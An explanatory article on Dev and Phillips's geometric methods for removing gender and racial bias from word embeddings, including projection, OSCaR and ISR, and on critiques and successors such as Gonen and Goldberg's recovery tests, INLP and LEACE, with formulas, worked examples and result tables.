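# Jeff M. Phillips's geometric methods for removing bias from word embeddings: their limits and their critics

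## How does Dev and Phillips's projection remove bias, and what did it achieve?

Jeff M. Phillips is a computer scientist at the University of Utah. From 2019 he and Sunipa Dev, then his doctoral student, published a series of methods for removing social bias from word embeddings, the tables of numbers that many language programs of the time used to represent words. These geometric methods treat a social distinction such as gender as a direction in space and change where words lie relative to it. The earliest and simplest, linear projection, deletes that direction.

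A word embedding gives each word a vector, typically of 300 numbers, computed from the words that appear around it in a large body of text. Words with similar contexts get nearby vectors. Two widely used techniques, word2vec and GloVe, produce static embeddings, in which a word has the same vector in every sentence. A single coordinate has no readable meaning, but differences between vectors often do. In *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment*, Dev (2020) gives the usual examples: "Spain" minus "Madrid" is close to "France" minus "Paris", and adding "man" minus "woman" to "queen" gives a vector near "king". A program can solve analogy puzzles this way, by addition and subtraction.

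Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) discovered in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that the same arithmetic also returns stereotypes. With word2vec vectors computed from Google News articles, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to x" gave "homemaker", and "father is to doctor as mother is to x" gave "nurse". They also generated 150 analogies to the pair "she" and "he" and showed each to ten American crowd workers. For 29 of them, such as sewing and carpentry or nurse and surgeon, at least five of the ten workers called the analogy stereotyped.

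Bolukbasi and colleagues also took ten gendered word pairs, subtracted one vector from the other in each ("she" minus "he", "woman" minus "man"), and found that one direction accounted for most of the variation in the ten differences. A unit vector v along it is the bias direction, and the dot product w·v measures how far a word w lies toward the female or the male end.

### Deleting the direction

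The method that Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, proposed applies one formula to every word in the vocabulary:

w' = w − (w·v)v

The product (w·v)v is the part of the word's vector along the bias direction, and the formula subtracts it. Suppose vectors had three coordinates instead of 300, v was (1, 0, 0) with male as the positive end, and "nurse" was (−0.3, 0.8, 0.1). Then w·v = −0.3, the part along v is (−0.3, 0, 0), and the new vector is (0, 0.8, 0.1). Every other word's first coordinate also becomes zero, so the embedding loses one dimension. Dev and Phillips expected that going from 300 dimensions to 299 would do little harm.

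The projection leaves the second and third coordinates of "nurse" unchanged, so any gender information in them remains. The result therefore depends on how well v captures the distinction, and Dev and Phillips had two ways of finding v.

Dev and Phillips start from gendered word pairs, as Bolukbasi et al. did in 2016. They stack the difference vectors into a matrix and take its top singular vector, which is the unit vector that maximizes the sum of its squared dot products with the differences. In their GloVe vectors, the largest singular value was almost twice the next one. Pairs of random words showed no such drop, which supports treating gender as roughly one direction.

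The other way uses first names. Dev and Phillips had noticed that many of the words farthest out along the gender direction were names. So they averaged the vectors of ten common female names (such as Mary, Victoria and Sarah), subtracted the average of ten male ones (such as John, William and George), and scaled the result to length 1. The names don't have to be paired, so the method can also be used for race or age, where pairs like "he" and "she" are hard to find.

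The dot product of the two directions is 0.809, which Dev and Phillips called a good approximation. That is high for a space of 300 dimensions, but the directions are still about 36 degrees apart. At most one of them can be "the" gender direction, and projecting out either one leaves 59 percent of the length of the other.

Dev and Phillips wanted to replace hard debiasing, which Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced in 2016. Hard debiasing makes the same subtraction, but only for words that ought to be neutral, which someone must first identify. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to pick 218 gender-specific words, then trained a linear classifier on them to find more. This gave them 6,449 gender-specific words in a vocabulary of three million, and they neutralized the rest. A further step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that each neutral word, such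 as "babysit", is equally far from both. The crowd workers judged 19 percent of analogies stereotyped before hard debiasing and 6 percent after.

Dev and Phillips dropped both the word list and the special treatment of pairs. This makes projection automatic but less selective, because "he" and "she" lose their gender component along with "nurse". Dev and Phillips say the two pronouns should end up in almost the same place, as if they were synonyms, while "man" and "woman" stay further apart because "man" has other uses, as in "mankind". Losing the difference between the pronouns is a problem for a program that has to work out whom "she" refers to, and the group's later rotation methods try to avoid it. In 2019 Dev and Phillips tried three damped variants of projection, which remove less of the gender component from words with a large component in other directions. The variants kept slightly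 more of the embedding's general ability to solve analogies and otherwise scored about the same as plain projection.

### Two ways of scoring an embedding

One measure Dev and Phillips used to find out how much bias was left was the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced it in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2016), adapting the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test of people's automatic associations, to word vectors. WEAT takes two groups of target words, such as career words ("executive", "salary", "office") and family words ("home", "parents", "wedding"), and two groups of attribute words, such as male words ("he", "son") and female words ("she", "daughter"). For each target word, it computes the average cosine similarity to the male words minus the average similarity to the female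 words. The score is the mean of these differences over the career words minus their mean over the family words, divided by their standard deviation over all the target words.

If every career word came out at +0.1 and every family word at −0.1, the gap would be 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.1, so the score would be 2, the maximum for groups of equal size. A score of 0 means no difference, and psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.8 large.

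Dev and Phillips devised the Embedding Coherence Test. It takes the average vector of a set of male words and the average of their female counterparts, and ranks a long list of professions by closeness to each. The score is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which runs from −1 to 1. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and the score is lower if, for example, "doctor" comes second in one and fortieth in the other. Dev and Phillips ran the test with gendered word pairs and again with names.

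### The 2019 results

The main experiment used GloVe vectors computed from a copy of Wikipedia with 4.57 billion words and punctuation marks, cut down to the 100,000 most frequent words. Dev and Phillips reported these scores, among others:

| Measure | Original | Hard debiasing | Projection, v from word pairs | Projection, v from names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, tested with word pairs (1 is best) | 0.798 | 0.917 | 0.996 | 0.943 |
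| Coherence, tested with names (1 is best) | 0.832 | 0.968 | 0.935 | 0.999 |
| WEAT, career and family (0 is best) | 1.623 | 1.221 | 1.233 | 1.219 |
| Occupation analogies (1 is best) | 0.128 | 0.145 | 0.283 | 0.291 |
| Word similarity, WordSim-353 (higher is better) | 0.637 | 0.537 | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| General analogies, Google set (higher is better) | 0.623 | 0.561 | 0.565 | 0.584 |

Much of this is good news for the simpler method. Coherence rose from 0.798 to 0.996, against 0.917 for hard debiasing. Individual analogies improved too: "man is to doctor as woman is to x" had returned "nurse" and now returned "physician". The row for occupation analogies generalizes that example. It gives the share of such puzzles in which the answer is a synonym or plural of the same profession, and projection more than doubled it. Projection also did little harm to the embedding's ordinary usefulness, with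 a drop of about 0.01 on word similarity where hard debiasing lost 0.1. (Bolukbasi and colleagues had found almost no such loss on their own word2vec vectors, so the damage may depend on the embedding.)

The coherence scores are somewhat suspect, though. When v comes from names, it is by definition the difference between the female and male averages, scaled to length 1. Subtracting each average's component along v therefore makes the two averages identical. Their rankings of the professions must then agree, so if the test uses the same twenty names, a score of 0.999 does little more than confirm the algebra. The 0.996 for word pairs is nearly as circular. Finding the direction with one kind of word and testing it with the other is more informative, and projection scored 0.943 and 0.935 on those tests. Hard debiasing, which also takes its direction from word pairs, scored 0.968 on names, higher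 than projection did with a direction from word pairs.

Another reason not to rely on coherence is that it rose to 0.963 even in a baseline test that left every difference between two words unchanged, including "she" minus "he". In that test, Dev and Phillips subtracted v itself from every word, which shifts the whole vocabulary by the same amount.

Projection lowered the WEAT score from 1.623 to about 1.22, still well above what counts as a large effect. Dev and Phillips acknowledged that projection and hard debiasing "do about the same" on this test. They based their claim that projection is more effective on the coherence and occupation-analogy tests, both of which they had devised. The lowest WEAT scores, between 1.03 and 1.16, came from an experiment they considered a failure, in which they randomly swapped gendered words in the Wikipedia text before computing the vectors. Their own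 table therefore showed remaining bias in the same year that the computational linguists Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg made such bias the centre of their critique of debiasing.

Coherence can be almost perfect while WEAT still shows a large effect, because coherence depends mainly on the size of the gap between male and female words and WEAT depends on the gap's direction. If every word vector is scaled to length 1, the gap is the average of the male words minus the average of the female words. A target word's average similarity to the male words minus its average similarity to the female words equals its dot product with this gap. Projection shrinks the gap, and two averages that nearly coincide will rank the professions in nearly the same order, which makes coherence high. But WEAT divides by the standard deviation of the associations, so shrinking every association tenfold leaves the score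 unchanged. In the example above, associations of +0.01 and −0.01 would give a score of 2, just as +0.1 and −0.1 did. The figures suggest that projection made the difference between male and female words much smaller, but that what remained of it still separated career words from family words.

The score does not measure how much bias there is, so its fall from 1.623 to 1.22 does not mean that only a quarter of the bias was removed. But a later program can pick up and amplify even a small difference if the difference has a consistent direction and helps with the task the program is trained for.

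### Race, ethnicity and age

Projection did better on WEAT for race than for gender. To test race, Dev and Phillips took twelve names common among African Americans (Darnell, Latonya) and twelve common among European Americans (Brad, Emily), and measured how strongly each group was associated with positive and negative words. The vectors also reflected harmful stereotypes about Hispanic people, with words such as "drugs" and "illegal" lying near the direction that separated Hispanic from European American names.

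Dev and Phillips used half of the names in each group to find the direction v and the other half to test the result. Averaged over three such splits, the WEAT score for African American and European American names fell from 1.803 to 0.425. For Hispanic and European American names, it fell from 1.461 to 0.480. The score for old-fashioned and recent names, a contrast meant to capture age, fell much less, from 0.915 to 0.704.

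I think the result for race is the most persuasive in the paper because it uses held-out names and a score that shrinkage alone cannot lower.

*Correction: the sentence above is garbled and should read "The result for race is the most persuasive in the paper, given the held-out names and a score that mere shrinkage cannot lower."*

The samples were small, however, with only six names per group on each side of a split.

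### Wrong inferences about people

All of these scores measure the vectors themselves. A program that uses an embedding passes the vectors through further layers of computation, so a change in the cosines between them may not affect its output. Dev, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*, therefore tested the output of such a program. They used natural language inference, a task in which a model classifies whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral).

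The inference probe consists of more than two million sentence pairs, which Dev and colleagues generated from a template with 164 occupations and three gendered word pairs. One pair is "The driver owns a cabinet" and "The man owns a cabinet". The first sentence doesn't reveal the driver's gender, so it neither entails nor contradicts the second, and the right answer is neutral. A model using GloVe vectors gave entailment the highest probability, 0.497. When the second sentence was "The woman owns a cabinet", the model gave contradiction a probability of 0.654. The probe's simplest score is the share of pairs for which neutral gets the highest probability, and an unbiased model would score 100 percent.

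With unaltered GloVe vectors, this time computed from a large crawl of the web, the share was 39.4 percent. Dev and colleagues then projected away the direction from "he" to "she", retrained the model on the altered vectors, and got 51.9 percent. Removing random directions instead gave 40.5 percent on average, so the gain came from removing the gender direction. Accuracy on the ordinary inference task went from 86.98 to 87.20 percent, which shows that the model was not simply answering "neutral" everywhere.

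The same procedure worked for nationality and religion, where Dev and colleagues paired sentences about people described in different ways, such as an "evil person" and a "French person". The neutral share rose from 76.0 to 88.7 percent for nationality and from 76.5 to 89.4 percent for religion, again on words not used to find the direction.

For gender, 48.1 percent of the inferences were still wrong after projection. The word vectors may not have caused all of these errors. The probe counts every non-neutral answer as wrong, so a model that infers both "man" and "woman" from "accountant" is marked wrong twice without favouring either. Dev and colleagues argued against attributing the failures to ordinary error, since the model got almost 90 percent of standard test items right. But they acknowledged that some failures might also come from the human-written sentence pairs used to train the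 model on the task, which contain stereotypes of their own. Projection cannot remove those stereotypes, and Dev and colleagues left open how to do so.

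## Can the bias still be recovered after projection?

Much of the bias can still be recovered after projection. Projection removes one direction out of 300, and the remaining 299 still hold a good deal of information about which words are stereotypically male or female. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) demonstrated this with a few simple experiments, and much of the later work on debiasing responds to that paper.

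Gonen and Goldberg tested hard debiasing and GN-GloVe, but not Dev and Phillips's projection. Hard debiasing makes the same subtraction as the projection but does not apply it to gendered words. GN-GloVe is a version of GloVe whose training pushes gender information into the last coordinate of each vector, so that users can drop that coordinate. Gonen and Goldberg first removed the words that each method treats as gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen". They then used the original vectors to give each remaining word a bias score, the dot product of its vector and the difference vector "he" minus "she", and measured how well the altered vectors predicted that score.

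In the first experiment, they took the 500 most male-biased and the 500 most female-biased words and ran k-means, an algorithm that groups vectors by proximity without seeing any labels. The two groups matched gender with 99.9 percent accuracy before hard debiasing and 92.5 percent after. For GN-GloVe, accuracy was 85.6 percent, compared with 100 percent for ordinary GloVe.

They also trained a classifier to predict whether words were biased male or female, using 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words for training and the other 4,000 for testing. The classifier was a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which can draw curved boundaries between classes. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Hard debiasing lowered the classifier's accuracy from 98.25 to 88.88 percent, and GN-GloVe lowered it from 98.65 to only 96.53 percent.

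After hard debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg's last measure was the correlation between a word's original bias score and the share of male-biased and female-biased words among its nearest neighbours. The correlation was 0.741 before hard debiasing and 0.686 after. Among professions it fell more, from 0.747 to 0.606.

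Some of the associations these tests recover are not stereotypes. The five most female-biased words in the hard-debiasing experiment included "mums", "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the male list had "rookie" and "training camp" near the top. An algorithm could separate many such words by topic alone, and a vector for "breastfeeding" should reflect its connection to women. But Gonen and Goldberg were worried about programs that learn from biased examples. A program that screens résumés could learn a preference for men from a few male-associated words and extend it to others, even if the résumés contained no pronouns. The accuracy of 88.88 percent on unseen words suggests that this would be easy.

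### Does it help to project every word?

In the paper that introduced the inference probe, Dev and colleagues wrote that projecting all words "avoids the trap of residual information" that Gonen and Goldberg had found in hard debiasing.

This reply doesn't work, because Gonen and Goldberg excluded the gendered words from the clustering and classification tests. Hard debiasing and projection apply the same subtraction to the tested words, apart from differences in scaling and in the choice of v. A classifier should therefore find in the projected vectors of "nurse" and "receptionist" whatever it can find in the hard-debiased ones.

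The algebra makes the same point. Take two words w and u and project both. Multiplying out the dot product of the new vectors gives

w'·u' = w·u − 2(w·v)(u·v) + (w·v)(u·v)(v·v)

and since v has length 1, this is

w'·u' = w·u − (w·v)(u·v)

Projection changes the dot product of two words by the product of their components along the bias direction v. These components are usually small, and their product is smaller still. If two vectors of length 1 each have a component of 0.2 along v, their dot product changes by only 0.04.

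This example again uses v = (1, 0, 0), with "nurse" at (−0.3, 0.8, 0.1), "receptionist" at (−0.2, 0.7, 0.3) and "engineer" at (0.3, −0.6, 0.2). Projection subtracts (−0.3)(−0.2) = 0.06 from the dot product of "nurse" and "receptionist", reducing it from 0.65 to 0.59. For "nurse" and "engineer", it subtracts (−0.3)(0.3) = −0.09, changing the dot product from −0.55 to −0.46. The cosines change even less. The first stays at 0.96 and the second goes from −0.91 to −0.90. After projection, none of the three words has a component along v, but anyone who knows that "nurse" was on the female side can guess that "receptionist" was too.

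In this example, the other two coordinates correlate with gender by design. The evidence that real vectors behave this way comes from Gonen and Goldberg's experiments.

Lauscher, Glavaš and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework for Implicit and Explicit Debiasing*, reported figures that seem to contradict Gonen and Goldberg. They generalized Dev and Phillips's projection. Instead of using matched pairs, they subtracted every word vector in one group from every word vector in the other, then removed the top singular vector of the differences. On three kinds of embedding, k-means accuracy fell from 91–100 percent to 57–63 percent, and the accuracy of an RBF classifier fell to about 50 percent.

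Lauscher and colleagues removed the direction between art words and science words, rather than a gender direction, and tested whether an algorithm could still tell "poetry" and "dance" from "physics" and "chemistry". Their experiment shows that removing the direction between two groups can make those same groups hard to separate. Gonen and Goldberg had instead removed the direction between "he" and "she" and then tried to separate other words. The test by Lauscher and colleagues was also small, with eight words in each group, and science words kept much of their association with male words. With GloVe, the WEAT score fell only from 1.28 to 0.95.

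### A proof in favour of projection

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that projection is, under certain conditions, equivalent to training the vectors on unbiased text. GloVe and word2vec implicitly compress a table that records how strongly each word co-occurs with every other word. Ethayarajh et al. call a word unbiased with respect to "man" and "woman" if its entries for the two are equal.

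If the vectors reproduce the table exactly, a word w's entries for "man" and "woman" differ by a constant times w·(man − woman). Projecting away man − woman makes this dot product zero, so the entries become equal. With several pairs, the projection has to remove every direction that the differences span. Dev and Phillips removed only the top singular vector, so the proof does not cover their method in that case. The proof also assumes that the vectors were not rescaled to length 1 beforehand.

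Even when all the conditions hold, the proof covers only the chosen word pairs. Removing the "man" minus "woman" direction does not necessarily equalize a word's relation to "policeman" and "policewoman", and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggested that this may be why words still cluster by gender. The clusters don't contradict the proof, because they reflect a word's relation to the rest of the vocabulary, which the proof doesn't cover.

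The same paper gives another reason to put less weight on WEAT. With a single word in each group, the choice of attribute words can reverse the result. "Door" scored as more male than "curtain" with the attribute words "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female with "man" and "woman".

### Removing many directions

If one direction is too few, an obvious remedy is to remove more of them and let the data decide which. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, did this with Iterative Nullspace Projection, or INLP. Gonen and Goldberg were both among the authors. The procedure has four steps:

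1. Label the words. Ravfogel and colleagues took the 7,500 most male-biased and 7,500 most female-biased words in a GloVe vocabulary, again scored by "he" minus "she", and 7,500 neutral ones.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels. Such a classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights define a direction.
3. Project every vector onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which the weighted sum is zero. With two classes, this is Dev and Phillips's formula with the classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, as v.
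4. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeat, until new classifiers do no better than guessing.

Before projection, a linear classifier distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with 100 percent accuracy. After 35 rounds of projection, accuracy fell to 49.3 percent, no better than chance.

Ravfogel and colleagues also compared ten rounds of INLP with removing ten hand-picked directions, each the difference between a pair of words such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father". A linear classifier could still label 80.7 percent of words correctly after the hand-picked directions were removed, compared with 54.4 percent after INLP. This is a serious problem for any method that starts from a short list of gendered pairs, because removing ten directions already goes further than removing Dev and Phillips's single direction.

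A small neural network with one hidden layer did much better against INLP, recovering the labels with 85.0 percent accuracy after all 35 rounds. An RBF classifier, the type that had succeeded against hard debiasing, did no better than chance on the same vectors, so one classifier's failure is weak evidence that the information is gone.

The neighbour correlation also stayed high, at 0.734 compared with 0.852 before projection. But this measure may be too strict. It labels neighbours by their original bias, so "chemist" still counts as male-biased if it is close to other scientific words that used to lean male. To bring the correlation to zero, a method would have to move "chemist" away from those words, which would be undesirable.

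### Why equal averages defeat linear classifiers

INLP needs many rounds partly because of how its classifiers choose a direction. A linear support vector machine maximizes the gap between two classes, so the words near the boundary determine the direction and the rest have little influence. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, used all the words instead. Their mean projection subtracts the average vector of one class from that of the other and projects away the difference. A single projection disturbed the rest of the embedding less than INLP did and lowered linear accuracy to 50.6 percent, which took INLP 14 rounds, but the neural network still scored 81.6 percent.

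Equalizing the class means works because a linear score's average over a class equals its value at the class's average vector. Once the two average vectors coincide, every linear score has the same mean in both classes. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) shows that the class means are equal if and only if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction.

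A loss is the penalty that training tries to minimize. It is convex if, as with squared error, the penalty for the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. With a convex loss, replacing every prediction in a class with the average prediction for that class cannot increase the expected loss. If the predictor is linear and the two classes have equal means, the average prediction is the same for both, so always predicting that number does at least as well as the linear predictor.

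LEACE, the method Belrose and colleagues derived from this, equalizes the means while changing the vectors as little as possible in average squared distance. It rescales the data so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, projects, and then undoes the rescaling.

Mean projection uses the same formula as Dev and Phillips's projection when the bias direction v is computed from first names, but Haghighatkhah and colleagues averaged 7,500 words per class, while Dev and Phillips averaged ten. Making the class means equal for those twenty names does not ensure that they are equal for other names or for thousands of stereotyped words, whose averages may differ in another direction. Haghighatkhah and colleagues warn that all such methods depend on how representative the labelled words are.

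### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers convex losses, and accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose two classes are equally large and the vectors have a single coordinate. Half of class A is at −1 and half at +1, and all of class B is at 0. Both means are 0, so a least-squares fit predicts the same value for every vector. But a threshold at 0.5 classifies half of A and all of B correctly, for an accuracy of 75 percent. Squaring the coordinate first separates the classes perfectly, because it puts all of A at 1 and leaves B at 0.

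The twenty names are a more extreme case. Unless their twenty vectors in 300 dimensions are linearly dependent, some linear score assigns 1 to nine of the female names, −19 to the tenth, and −1 to all ten male names. Both groups then average −1, as equal means require, but a threshold at 0 still classifies nineteen of the twenty names correctly.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out two further limits. The means are equal only on the data used to compute them, so some linear information can reappear in new data. An attribute hidden in the whole data set can also still be visible within a subgroup, such as nurses, as Ravfogel and colleagues had already noted.

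Sometimes this is unavoidable. Suppose 80 percent of the women in a set of biographies are nurses and 20 percent are engineers, with the figures reversed for men. A linear score that averages 1 for nurses and 0 for engineers, regardless of gender, then averages 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. Making these two averages equal while still separating the occupations requires a difference between women and men within at least one occupation. He et al. proved this in general for two associated yes-or-no attributes, and found such leaks after LEACE in all four image models they tested on photographs of faces.

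### Erasing nonlinear information

The altered vectors are protected against every classifier only if they are statistically independent of the attribute, which means that their whole distribution, not just their mean, is the same for each group. Belrose and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that no practical method can achieve this without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. They noted that, in the worst case, a vector could contain the attribute in encrypted form. Saillenfest and Lemberger still called the problem largely open in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025).

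Two papers from 2026 made progress on preventing this recovery, using vectors that language models compute for whole texts instead of static word vectors. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) trained a series of small networks to reduce a measure of dependence between the vectors and the attribute to be removed, which is zero only when the two are independent. They then tried to predict the attribute from the new vectors with several nonlinear classifiers and reported the highest accuracy. On three data sets, that accuracy was 8 to 14 percentage points above chance with the best earlier method and close to chance with Obliviator.

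The procedure lost more of the information needed for the intended task, such as predicting a person's profession, when it could not use that task's labels. With labels, and with vectors from the more capable model DeepSeek, it could remove almost all gender information with only a mild loss in predicting professions. Even when the classifiers tested do no better than chance, another classifier might still recover gender, as the RBF result for INLP showed.

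In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train one network to compress a vector into a code and another to rebuild the vector from the code and the person's gender. They proved that if the code is independent of gender and the rebuilding is perfect, no classifier can recover gender from the code, and the code keeps all the vector's other information. Training on a finite data set does not guarantee either condition. In experiments on biographies, their method retained more information about professions than Obliviator did at comparable levels of erasure.

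The proof also assumes that gender is independent of everything worth keeping. In ordinary text, however, gender and occupation are correlated, and Simai and colleagues acknowledge that no method can then completely erase one and fully preserve the other. In their simulations, a weak dependence did only a little damage.

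## Does rotating concepts apart work better than deleting one?

Gonen and Goldberg had complained that debiasing deletes too little, but Phillips's own group argued in *OSCaR* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2021) that projection deletes too much. The group tested whether a language inference model would judge that "A matriarch sold a watch" entails "A woman sold a watch". With unaltered GloVe vectors, the model gave entailment a probability of 97 percent. After projection, the probability fell to 16 percent, and "neutral" became the most probable answer. A matriarch is a woman by definition, so projection had removed knowledge along with the stereotypes. Projection also weakens the link between "pregnant" and "mother", which a program may need to work out whom a sentence is about.

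Their alternative, Orthogonal Subspace Correction and Rectification (OSCaR), keeps both concepts. It takes two that ought to be unrelated, such as gender and occupation, and turns one away from the other until they are perpendicular.

### How OSCaR moves the words

1. Find a unit vector for each concept, v1 for gender and v2 for occupation, and measure the angle α between them.
2. Take the plane that v1 and v2 span. Each word vector has a part in this plane, which two coordinates describe, and a part outside it, which takes up the other 298.
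3. Turn the part in the plane. A vector along v1 stays where it is, a vector along v2 turns by 90° − α, and the others turn by something in between.
4. Put the two parts back together, leaving the 298 other coordinates as they were.

The third step is a graded rotation. For a word at an angle φ from v1, on the same side as v2, the turn is

(90° − α) × φ/α if φ is at most α, and

(90° − α) × (180° − φ)/(180° − α) if φ is larger.

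Suppose v1 is at 0° and v2 is at 60°. Then v2 turns by 30°, to 90°. A word at 30° is halfway between v1 and v2, so it turns half as much, by 15°, to 45°. A word at 120°, halfway between v2 and the opposite of v1, also turns by 15°, to 135°. On the other side of v1, each vector turns by the same amount as the vector opposite it.

The graded rotation stretches the 60° between the two concepts to 90° and squeezes the remaining 120° into 90°. An ordinary rotation would turn every vector by the same angle, leaving the concepts 60° apart.

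The paper's method section keeps gender fixed and rotates occupation, but the experiments rotate gender instead. In the experiments, the fixed direction v1 is occupation, which Dev and colleagues computed from ten words such as "scientist", "nurse" and "banker", and the rotated direction v2 is the difference between "he" and "she".

### What OSCaR keeps and what it loses

To measure how much valid gender information survives, Dev and colleagues adapted WEAT. Their version tests whether words like "man" and "brother" are closer to "he", and "woman" and "sister" closer to "she", so a high score is good. They also wrote about 47,000 sentence pairs in which gender settles that the answer is entailment ("The lady bought a bagel", "The woman bought a bagel"), and as many in which it settles that the answer is contradiction. The results for GloVe were:

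| Measure | Original | Projection | Hard debiasing | INLP | OSCaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT, stereotyped occupations (0 is best) | 1.768 | 0.618 | 0.241 | 0.495 | 0.235 |
| Neutral answers on the inference probe (higher is better) | 29.6% | 39.7% | 32.7% | 53.9% | 41.4% |
| Valid association with "he" and "she" (higher is better) | 1.845 | 0.385 | 1.667 | 0.789 | 1.361 |
| Valid association with first names (higher is better) | 1.874 | 1.389 | 0.822 | 0.873 | 1.543 |
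| Correct gender entailments | 96.7% | 86.5% | 89.1% | 79.3% | 91.1% |
| Correct gender contradictions | 88.8% | 71.3% | 75.2% | 63.4% | 75.9% |

OSCaR outperforms projection in every row, but by only 2 to 5 percentage points on the inference tasks. INLP, which projects away dozens of directions, produces by far the most neutral answers about occupations and the fewest correct answers about gender. OSCaR also loses information, with a share of correct contradictions 13 points below the original, and 58.6 percent of its answers on the inference probe are still wrong.

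The row for "he" and "she" exaggerates OSCaR's advantage. Those two words also defined the gender direction, so projection, which makes them practically identical, was bound to do badly. When Dev and colleagues took the direction from first names instead, projection scored 1.778 on the same test and OSCaR 1.847. A method can also get a good retention score by changing the embeddings very little, so the score is meaningful only if the bias score also falls.

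Deleting more directions does not reliably lower bias further. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) removed the principal components of the differences between gendered word pairs, one at a time, from three kinds of static embedding. Removing the first component alone, which accounted for about 48 percent of the variation, brought neutral words' average projection onto the gender direction close to zero. WEAT scores fell more slowly and sometimes went back up. Each additional removal also moved the vectors further from their original positions, and words tended to lose more of their original neighbours.

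### Recoverable gender is intended

OSCaR aims only to make the gender direction and the occupation direction independent of each other. It deliberately keeps gender in the vectors, because a model cannot infer that a matriarch is a woman without it. A classifier should therefore have little trouble predicting gender from OSCaR's vectors, which would be a failure for a method meant to erase gender but is not one for OSCaR. *VERB* (Rathore, Dev and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the same group on a tool for visualizing these methods, acknowledges that associations between individual gendered words and occupations can remain.

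The clusters that Gonen and Goldberg found can also remain. The dot product of "nurse" and "receptionist" is the sum of a part from the plane and a part from the other 298 coordinates. OSCaR changes only the first part and preserves every vector's length. If the two words are close outside the plane, they stay close there, and a program can still apply what it has learned about nurses to receptionists. OSCaR is therefore a poor choice for keeping a résumé-screening program from learning gender.

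Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, criticized several earlier attempts to preserve useful information during erasure, including one by Dev and colleagues, for abandoning the guarantee that no linear classifier can recover the concept. Their own method, SPLICE, keeps the guarantee and uses a slanted projection to preserve the vectors' covariance with a chosen label, such as a person's profession. In the example with directions 60° apart, ordinary projection along v1 would move v2 and shorten it to 87 percent of its length. Leaving aside a rescaling step, SPLICE removes v1 and leaves v2 unchanged, which no projection can do if the two directions coincide.

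The slant of the projection often makes no difference. Holstege and colleagues proved that a new linear classifier trained on the altered vectors, without any penalty on large weights, makes the same predictions for every projection that deletes the same directions. SPLICE helps when there is such a penalty or when the later layers of a model stay fixed. But SPLICE still deletes gender, so it doesn't fix the matriarch example.

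### Why OSCaR's concepts are not perpendicular

Two years after OSCaR, Phillips and other colleagues reported in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vectorized Language Representations with Iterative Orthogonalization* (Aboagye, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) that it does not make two concept directions orthogonal, as it is meant to. They applied it to gender and pleasantness, then computed the two directions again from the altered vectors. The dot product of the directions, which should have been zero, had risen from 0.029 to 0.128. After ten rounds of the procedure, it was 0.667.

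OSCaR can fail to separate two concepts because it rotates each word around the origin, while a concept direction is a difference between words. Suppose the male, female, pleasant and unpleasant words all lie far from the origin, at about 40° in the plane. OSCaR turns them all by nearly the same angle, and the differences between them turn with them, so the angle between the two concepts hardly changes.

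Aboagye and colleagues corrected this with Iterative Subspace Rectification, or ISR. Each concept now needs two word lists, and its direction is the difference between their averages. ISR subtracts the mean of the four averages from every vector in the vocabulary, which places the four groups around the origin. It then applies OSCaR's graded rotation, adds the mean back, recomputes the directions and repeats. The dot product between the directions fell to 0.007 after one round and 0.000 after three.

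The WEAT score for gender and pleasantness was initially 0.610. OSCaR lowered it to 0.385 and ISR to 0.026, while projection raised it to 0.825. The increase does not necessarily mean that projection added bias, because a small but consistent remaining association can still produce a high WEAT score.

ISR's score of 0.026 is less impressive than it looks. For vectors of length 1, the numerator of WEAT is the dot product of two differences: the average male word vector minus the average female one, and the average pleasant word vector minus the average unpleasant one. ISR drives almost this same quantity to zero, and Aboagye and colleagues computed the score on the same words they used to fit ISR.

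ISR does keep the concepts themselves intact. Aboagye and colleagues split the male and female lists at random and tested whether each half was still closer to the other half of its own list. The score was 1.767 originally, 1.768 after ISR, 1.587 after OSCaR, 1.269 after projection and 0.553 after INLP. Because the concepts are perpendicular, each can also have its own coordinate. A program that ranks résumés could ignore the gender coordinate, and one that resolves pronouns could use it. (Ignoring it amounts to projection again, so the clusters in the other coordinates would remain.)

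Retention is lower when the two concepts overlap in meaning. In one experiment, Aboagye and colleagues separated gendered words, gendered names and pleasantness from one another. The directions for words and names started with a dot product of 0.82. After ten rounds they were nearly perpendicular, but the split-list score for gendered words had fallen from 1.767 to 1.103. Some loss is hard to avoid because "she" and "Mary" are both female, so making gender in words unrelated to gender in names has to distort at least one of them.

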